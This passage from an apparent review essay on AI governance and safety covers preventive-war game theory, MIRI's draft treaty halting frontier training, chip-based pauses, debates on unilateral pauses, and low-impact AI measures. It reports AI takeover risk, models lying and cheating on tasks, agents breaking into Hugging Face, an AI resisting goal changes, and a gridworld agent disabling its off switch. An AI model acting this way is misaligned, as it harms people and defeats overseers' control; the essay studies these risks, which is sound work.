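If a state thinks being overrun is five times as bad as the war, it should attack when *p* is above 20%. The leader will overrun a rival only if a decisive advantage is possible, the leader is on course to get one, and it wants to use it in this way. A rival that gives each of these conditions an independent 50% chance has a *p* of only 12.5%, so it should wait. These figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that an attack always removes the threat. If attacks can fail, the rival needs a higher *p* to justify one.

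### How a leader could show that it won't overrun others

Patell and Guest want the United States to consider lowering *p* by demonstrating restraint, convincing its rivals in advance that it won't threaten their survival even if AI lets it do so easily. They want to protect the United States, which would suffer badly from a preventive war even if it won. Their proposals concern the government, although companies build the AI, partly because foreign powers may not distinguish between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman ability at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

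The difficulty is that a promise the leader makes today has to hold when it has far more power. Patell and Guest adapt a standard model from international relations to study this. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader first sends a signal that requires some sacrifice. The rival then attacks or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

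Suppose, for illustration, that the leader would lose 10 units of value in a war, and that dominance is worth 50 units to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The model covers four kinds of loss.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |
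| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow its rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |

A restrained leader cannot prove its restraint by spending money on a gesture, because an aggressive leader would be willing to spend as much. The restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. The rival therefore cannot tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

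If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, even an aggressive leader will keep its promise, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. But a country that dominates the world may not care about its reputation, and voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A leader's intentions can also change between making the promise and gaining dominance. The rival will attack anyway if it thinks a restrained leader is likely enough to turn aggressive.

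These results are about a simplified game. Patell and Guest's practical proposals rest more on judgement, and they think no single measure would be enough. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could also write that principle into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. Such laws would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

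The measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon announces new limits on secret AI weapons, foreign governments may conclude that it will soon have such weapons. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

Their more speculative ideas aim to penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, although each side would then try to fool the sensors. Or it could install a switch that cuts power to its own military data centres if it strikes first, but a false alarm would also disarm it.

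The most ambitious way to reassure China would be to build an AI that refuses to help anyone overrun another country. For the refusal to last, the AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limit. Developers don't know how to guarantee this. If they could, the AI would resist changes to its goals, which many safety researchers want developers to be able to make when something goes wrong. The measure could therefore make it harder for anyone to correct a misaligned AI.

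Patell and Guest concede that restraint is hard to prove to a rival that is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about an unsure rival, since a little reassurance may be enough to keep *p* below the level at which the rival would attack. The reassurance need not be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

### Whether there has to be a race

Rendall and colleagues think that the United States should avoid starting the competition. The three risks their title refers to are that a country that races loses to its rival, that it provokes a war, and that humanity loses control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. They consider the third potentially far worse, and they criticise scholars of international relations for neglecting it.

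They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of China racing. They don't think Washington has consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Their judgement rests on public evidence, which wouldn't include a secret programme. But if they are right, American talk of a race could persuade China to begin one.

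Their proposals include agreements between states, but they expect these to face some of the obstacles that have long hindered the international control of atomic energy. They have more confidence in safety research, because a state can do it alone and share the results. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. As a Cold War precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

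The precedent supports only part of the proposal. A lock makes a nuclear weapon harder to misuse without making it more powerful. An alignment technique can make a superintelligence safer for everyone, but it can also give the state that owns it a reliable tool against its rivals. A government will want to share such a technique if it fears a rogue AI more than its rival, but may keep it secret if it fears its rival more.

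## The argument for an agreed halt to frontier AI research

Governments that share their safety research can keep building more powerful AI. MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act began, now wants them to agree to stop. Four people who work on governance at MIRI proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using the AI they already have.

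The change follows from MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Nobody can safely carry out a pivotal act without first aligning a powerful AI, but a halt doesn't require one. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. As evidence, they point out that users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and that the models still cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts. They concede that governments don't yet have the will for a halt, but they want a draft agreement ready in case world leaders become alarmed.

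Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to the older plan because nobody consented to it. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, she says Yudkowsky wanted his own team at MIRI to build an AI and commit a pivotal act, which she calls a coup. Shapira replies that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer. A treaty would at least give governments a say.

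Paul Christiano is a more surprising supporter of slowing down, since in 2022 he expected many smaller defences to be enough. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the world should probably slow down now. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His reason for not waiting, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, the system would probably leak or be stolen. Christiano therefore wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, which is a smaller demand than MIRI's.

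This fits the picture in Carlsmith (2026), *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, of a capability frontier that has to stay within a safety range. Carlsmith calls the ability to hold the frontier back when safety requires it "capability restraint". Gradual defence may need that ability as much as MIRI's plan does.

### What MIRI's draft would ban

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft sets two thresholds.

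| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit on training compute is lower than what companies had already used for models released by 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would let people keep using these models but not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows what scale is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm.

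*AI breakout time* gives another reason to set the limit low. Existing models already speed up work on their successors, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. *AI breakout time* argues that if states stop at a higher level, a state that breaks the agreement has less progress left to make and makes it faster.

The limit on training also has to come early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to control inference (the running of a trained model), and limits on training matter less. Scher and colleagues agree and add that controls on inference would be more invasive. It may already be partly too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so at least some existing models can do serious damage when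 someone merely runs them.

The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they don't think the limit on training would hold without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The threshold for banning a training run is 100 times the threshold for requiring approval, so after a little over four years of such progress, a run small enough to need no approval could produce what a banned run would produce today.

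A single discovery could sharply reduce the computation AI needs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. The proposed ban exempts work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues hope it will do little damage outside AI, though they admit it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

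### How members would check and enforce it

Chips are the easiest part to check, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Members would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.

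At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the monitored chips to confirm that they were running existing models rather than training new ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could also question staff on site. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

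*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a much less confident assessment of technical checks. Its author would want at least one of three things: proof that accounts for over 95% of a chip's computation or memory use, memory wipes every few minutes, or a recalculation of outputs that leaves almost no room for hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Inspectors with access to the building may need less from the technology, but this assessment suggests that the plan depends on people for now.

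Research is harder to detect than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the draft agreement permits. If one of these runs used an unfamiliar algorithm, somebody had probably done banned research.

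Although these checks can reveal secret violations, they can't stop a country from breaking the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition and put pressure on states that stayed out, first with controls on chip exports and then with sanctions. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the effort.

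Yudkowsky asked Critch what violence he had in mind for countries that refused monitoring. The draft's main text addresses that question only in general terms. In the worst case, the coalition would do what states threaten to do under MAIM, but it would act on a shared rule and inspectors' findings, whereas under MAIM each state relies on its own guess about a rival.

### The side effects of a halt

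A successful halt would be close to a pivotal act. A delay counts as one only if people can extend it for as long as safety work takes, which is what Scher and colleagues intend. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for years, experts agree on methods for superintelligence, and governments can control its misuse. Many states would act together, without an AI, to coerce those that refused, so Critch would probably call the halt a pivotal process. It would still be an enormous intervention with unintended consequences.

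#### Surveillance and concentrated power

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes critics' common prediction that chip controls would lead to a global surveillance state. It compares chips to drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. American factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs already register with the government and accept inspections. The post defends a proposal called Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would do much the same. According to the post, this would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

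The comparison works well for hardware, but not for MIRI's ban on research, which would require officials to find out what thousands of people are thinking about and telling one another. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research and carry out extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse. The fact that governments already carry out surveillance is a weak reason to accept more of it, but the nuclear precedent shows that a state can restrict one field without restricting science in general.

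The draft would also concentrate power, since the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Plan A goes further in one respect, by eventually letting either country stop the chips in data centres at any time. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course carries far more. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control it. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, though it is less reassuring for people in countries with no seat on the council.

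#### Hidden projects

A halt makes a secret project more valuable, because the state that runs it no longer has competitors. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent such projects. They acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between the danger of somebody else's secret project and the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

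They could have made cheating much slower by proposing to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and because they thought a harsher plan would get less political support.

#### Benefits forgone

A halt would sacrifice less than some critics assume, because existing AI would continue to run. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a mutual pause repeatedly explains this to an opponent who keeps picturing one country giving up chatbots while China races ahead.

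The larger fear is that research would never recover. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that huge investment drives present progress and that investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". After that, only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

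Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear that a halt would be permanent so odd that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so good. She seems right that a halt need not be permanent, since wolajacy's argument about investment explains only why a restart would be slow, though a slow restart also has drawbacks.

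A rough calculation shows how long a halt could last before the delay led to more deaths than the halt prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, and a halt would remove a 10% chance of everyone dying. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the halt would save 800 million lives in expectation, about as many as would be lost in 13 years of delay. With a 50% risk, the break-even delay is about 67 years. Both assumptions are extreme, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay.

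Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. A short pause would be more attractive if AI could do the alignment research. They think using AI this way might work if developers were far more cautious than the industry is today, but that early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

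### When a pause is in a state's own interest

The usual objection to a treaty is that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to find out when this is true. Its model centres on the possibility that catastrophe is worse than a rival's victory, which Leonard Dung, a co-author, had set aside in his earlier paper against racing.

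Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. Its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so with *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states get −*C*. A winner that paused is always safe, whereas one that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. Racing also makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The last parameter, *Δ*, is the leader's advantage in ability.

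If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^(0.15/*σ*). If two states are equally capable, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each has an even chance of winning when both pause. If only one races, its odds rise to about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If *C* is 3, catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, both compared with losing. The state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. The table gives one state's expected payoff in all four cases.

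| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. It should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 48% likely to do so. Roussel and colleagues call this situation *Trust*, and it is one of four "strategic worlds" in the model:

- In *Preemption*, both states race. For equal states with the numbers above, this happens when *C* is below about 1.6.
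- In *Trust*, each state wants to match the other. This covers values of *C* from about 1.6 to 8.9.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced. This requires a *C* above about 8.9.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races. This can happen only when one state is well ahead.

Subversion is the worst case for a treaty. It arises when *C* is still 3 but one state has a lead of 0.2, which makes that state 88% likely to win if both make the same choice. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. The rival prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Inspections can solve the problem in Trust, where each state only needs reassurance. In Subversion, the weaker state would cheat even if it trusted the leader completely, so the treaty also needs to include a reward for pausing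 or a penalty for racing.

Pausing becomes attractive at lower values of *C* if winning brings a smaller advantage or if states are less sure how to build superintelligence. With *σ* at 0.2, for example, equal states should match a rival's pause once *C* reaches about 0.8.

The model is a poor guide to MIRI's draft because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets a superintelligence, and a perfectly safe one. That describes a careful race more than a halt of several decades, in which nobody would have a superintelligence for a long time. In the model, the states also choose only once, so neither can react when it catches the other cheating.

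The model refutes the claim that racing is always better, but it doesn't settle whether racing is better for the United States and China, which depends on how their leaders rate the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of national safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns scientists and voters. Leaders in 2026 may put *C* much lower than it suggests.

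### A pause built into the chips

MIRI's inspectors would have to tell training from inference on chips that can do both. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed changing the chips instead. Three of them, all Berkeley professors, summarised this "hardwired pause" in Mint. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, and governments would gradually retire the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

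In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, philosopher Wesley Holliday explains that inference-only chips restrict certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only approved models, for instance by building one model's design and parameters into the circuits. Chips with a built-in model already exist, but few customers want one that will be obsolete when the next model comes out, a drawback that would largely disappear during a pause.

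The professors claim that the pause could last a decade or more because the chip supply chain is so narrow. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the mirrors in them come from a single German company, Zeiss. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

They admit that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer. But they say an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go far beyond models such as OpenAI's Astra. The evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving customers.

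How long this remains true depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, as the professors acknowledge. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a run that needs 300,000 chips today will need about 1,200 in five years and about five in ten years. At that rate, evaders could hide long before the decade ended. Progress might be slower during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips on which to test new algorithms. Still, ten years looks optimistic without some limit on research.

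The plan also needs a fairly complete count of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. Companies that own the approved models could become protected monopolies. To reduce the harm to science, the professors suggest internationally governed "preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared projects.

### Whether one company should pause alone

Most people in this debate would prefer a global pause, but they disagree about what a careful company should do until there is one. On 31 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published a long attack on what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). This is the view that a company that takes the danger seriously should stop at once, and its employees should quit, whether or not anyone else follows.

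In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants a fallback. In his Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead of the rest. When they are on the brink of superintelligence, they pause together and use their very advanced AI to work on alignment, then release a superintelligence just before the less careful companies catch up. Alexander considers this dangerous, but can't think of much better if the race continues. He objects to SURA because it sacrifices Plan C for at most a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A.

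Plan C has the same tight timetable as a pivotal act. Alexander gives leads of two and six months as examples, but recent leads on public benchmarks have typically been shorter than two months.

On 3 November, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacks only the weakest kind of pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller capability experiments. It decides for itself what counts as stopping, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Its staff move to alignment and product work instead of leaving. If nobody follows, the company resumes training.

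This removes much of Alexander's objection. The company loses part of its lead but keeps the people who would carry out Plan C. It might also persuade others to stop by setting an example, which a company that only promises to join a future pause can't do.

Irving also disputes the idea that companies will more readily agree to a conditional pause, in which each company stops if the others do. Each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on such evidence. His own proposal still partly has this problem, because the company has to decide when the others have failed to follow. A fixed end date would make that decision easier, but rivals would also know how long they need to wait.

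In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz is more willing to defend people who stop. He thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm obviously have some effect, and that reasonable versions of SURA might help even Plan C. He agrees with Alexander that people should work for a global pause while preparing for failure, but denies that there is any consensus for SURA without a fallback.

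Mowshowitz also quotes an exchange in which Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working, while Oliver Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explains that he started from a 25% chance of doom overall and cut it by a little more than half, because a really good Plan C would be a much better situation than he expects. His figure is one guess adjusted by another, so it shouldn't carry much weight in the decision to keep racing.

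In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good ones accelerate to get there first. He also argues that racing conflicts with Alexander's own earlier writing, which favored methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is like violence in this respect, because a company that is wrong about its own virtue can race just as well as one that is right.

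Alexander would presumably reply that the others will race anyway. If so, the company loses influence by holding back and gains little, like the one group in ten that drops out in the unilateralist's curse. Buterin's objection is strongest if companies race partly because other companies do. An advantage of Irving's pause is that the company can test this, with limited losses, by seeing whether anyone responds.

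### Official policy at the end of 2026

The industry has moved further towards a slowdown than governments have. After the Hugging Face attack, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

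Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already gone a little further in a January interview, which Shapira replays in *Special Report*. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too, he answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators whatever others did. In a follow-up essay he lists five elements he thinks any effective law should contain, and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make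 the risks very small, because Anthropic's strategy depends on it. That belief is the main difference between Amodei and MIRI, though they could agree on many of the same inspections.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and those terms do not limit training or research.

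Before Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both governments to use the meeting to create more time for AI safety. Axios reported afterwards that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel and dialogue could become the first stage of the gradual approach that Scher and colleagues recommend, which begins with transparency and confidence-building, but they fall far short of a count of the world's chips. After the summit, Nautilus reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

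The United States could begin a halt without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary, compulsory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. This would be a stopgap until better rules let training resume.

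## Whether an AI can do one large task and change little else

Unlike a halt, most pivotal acts require people to trust an AI with an enormous task. An AI that melts every GPU has to leave hospitals, power stations and people alone, and its operators need to know beforehand that it will. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, illustrated this problem with a deliberately silly task, painting every car on Earth pink.

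Most of the difficulty is in meeting all the conditions implied by "just". An AI that just paints the cars pink doesn't paint everything else in case it counts as a car. It doesn't use cheaper white paint under pink lamps, choose a poisonous paint, or run over people who stand in its way. It doesn't build a second AI without its restrictions, or microscopic painting machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. If its operators press an abort button halfway through, it stops, and so do any machines it has released.

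In 2018 Yudkowsky posed a harder version, the strawberry problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the task as getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate and do nothing else. Nobody can make such strawberries today, so an AI that does must be very capable. If it puts them on the right plate, its builders have given it a goal of their choosing. Whether it is safe depends on whether it also does nothing else.

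### Measuring how much an AI changes

Builders could give the AI a list of harms to avoid, but the list would have to be complete, and a more capable AI can do things that nobody thought to list. Impact measures are meant to replace the list with a penalty on large changes of any kind, in the hope that "large" is easier to define than "bad". If someone asks an AI with such a penalty to fill a cauldron, it has a reason to use a bucket instead of a self-replicating robot that would flood the neighbourhood, even if nobody has told it that floods are bad.

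To measure impact, builders have to choose a baseline, the course of events with which they compare the AI's actions. They also need a way to score the difference, and the AI has to predict both courses of events. There are three obvious baselines:

- the world as it was when somebody switched the AI on
- the world as it would be by now if the AI had never acted
- the world as it would be if the AI did nothing from this moment on

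Stuart Armstrong, who made some of the earliest proposals, used a version of the second. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he imagines an AI that writes the code for another AI, which will do the job. A random event occasionally erases the code before it runs. The first AI forecasts a huge number of quantities both for the case where the code runs and for the case where it is erased, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the number of funny cat pictures people view each minute. If the two sets of forecasts nearly match, the plan counts as low impact.

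### How a measure can fail

Every action affects everything, if only slightly. When someone twitches a thumb, the gravity of the moving atoms eventually disturbs other atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If an AI is penalized for how many things its actions affect, every action gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't influence what the AI does. This problem might not show up in training, because while the AI has a crude picture of the world, most of its actions seem to affect only a few things. The penalty works then, but stops working once the AI has learned enough physics.

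Penalizing an AI for how far its actions move things is a problem in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere. A butterfly flapping its wings can change where a hurricane forms a year later, so almost anything the AI does will rearrange the atmosphere. Since the AI incurs that penalty anyway, steering a hurricane at a target adds nothing to it.

The AI may also try to cancel the good it was supposed to do. Suppose its operators want it to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the death rate, which is a large change, so the AI kills enough people to bring the rate back to the baseline. Similarly, an AI that has just made a catastrophe less likely through a pivotal act could reduce its measured impact by releasing something that might build a hostile AI.

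An AI could also keep the world close to a baseline by controlling it. It might install a weather-control system so that its later actions don't disturb the weather, or alter its programmers' brains so that they behave as if it had never acted. In the extreme case, it might spread through the galaxy to hold everything in place.

Armstrong noticed a failure that arises when two AIs share a job and each would take over all of it if the other stopped. Each calculates that the world would look much the same without its own contribution, so it counts its impact as almost zero, even though together they transform the world.

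#### Counting only what the AI can predict

Armstrong deals with chaos by comparing forecasts, so that only predictable changes count. In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a critic tested this by imagining an AI that only answers mathematical questions. It answers "yes", which makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out and, to cancel out this effect, escapes and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

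Another commenter replied that the AI can't predict whether a sneeze will prevent a hurricane or cause one. Its forecast for Florida is the same whether it answers or not, so it has no expected change to cancel. The commenter added that an AI can always do nothing, and will choose to if its job is worth at most 1 point and taking control of the weather would bring more than 1 point in penalties.

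This seems right about the hurricane, but it also excuses harm that an AI causes through ignorance. An AI that has never studied what a chemical does to people would receive no penalty for releasing it. The measure would also change whenever the AI got better at prediction, so good behaviour from a weak system would be little evidence that a strong one would behave well.

Even when changes are predictable, there is no obvious way to measure their size. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would count as a far smaller impact than that shift. People care more about lives than orbits, so the builders have to put some information about human values into the measure, which they had hoped to avoid.

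An AI that tries as hard as it can to minimise a flawed measure will tend to find the flaws. Yudkowsky therefore lists "mild optimisation" as a separate problem. He wants an AI that paints a car, keeps its other effects reasonably small, and then stops. Telling the AI to settle for a good enough result isn't sufficient, because it can get one by rewriting itself as an AI that optimises as hard as it can.

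### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned several of these failures into experiments. They worked at DeepMind, and their idea was that a harmful side effect usually closes off options. Someone who breaks a vase can no longer bring about any future in which the vase is whole. Their measure is

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*r*(*b* → *x*) − *r*(*s* → *x*), 0).

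Here *s* is the state the AI has produced and *b* is the baseline state. The sum covers all *n* possible states *x* of the world. The reachability *r*(*s* → *x*) is 1 if the world is already in state *x*, gets smaller with every step the AI would need to get there, and is 0 if the AI can never get there. The measure is the average loss of reachability, counting gains as zero. If breaking a vase in a world with ten states makes four states unreachable that the AI could otherwise have reached almost at once, the impact is close to 0.4.

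An older measure penalized the AI only for being unable to return to the baseline. Breaking one vase already brought the maximum penalty, so the AI had no incentive to avoid breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases, because that makes more states unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in gridworlds, tiny worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the AI walks to a goal. In another, the AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls off the end. In a third, a box blocks the AI's way, and if the AI takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner where the box stays for good. The table shows what the AI learned to do with relative reachability as the penalty.

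| World | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: AI never acted | Baseline: AI skips its latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the customer's dish off the belt | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the dish alone |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Saves the vase |
| Box | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route |

With the starting state as the baseline, a customer eating sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the AI prevents it, which is a small case of freezing the world. In the vase world, the vase would break if the AI never acted. With inaction as the baseline, keeping the vase intact adds to the penalty, so the AI collects its reward and then lets the vase break. The last baseline avoids both mistakes because it is updated as the AI acts. Once the vase is off the belt, the next baseline includes an intact vase,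 so the AI has nothing to undo.

The experiments chose the penalty weight by a method that could not be used for a real task AI. For each combination of world and penalty, the researchers tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the AI. To tune the weight for a pivotal act this way, the operators would have to let the AI attempt the act eight times.

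Krakovna and colleagues also admit that the exact formula is impractical outside gridworlds, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. "Doing nothing" can also be a bad baseline. If an AI driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so relative to that baseline the AI may spill the passengers' coffee without penalty. In a fourth gridworld, with inaction as the baseline, an AI penalised only for losses disabled its off switch to finish its job. Penalising gains as well prevented this, but it also gives an AI less reason to make changes people want.

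### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner and two other researchers developed a measure that penalises gains and losses alike. It replaces the states in Krakovna's formula with a set of other goals the AI might have had. After each action, the AI receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*N*) × Σ |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, ∅)|.

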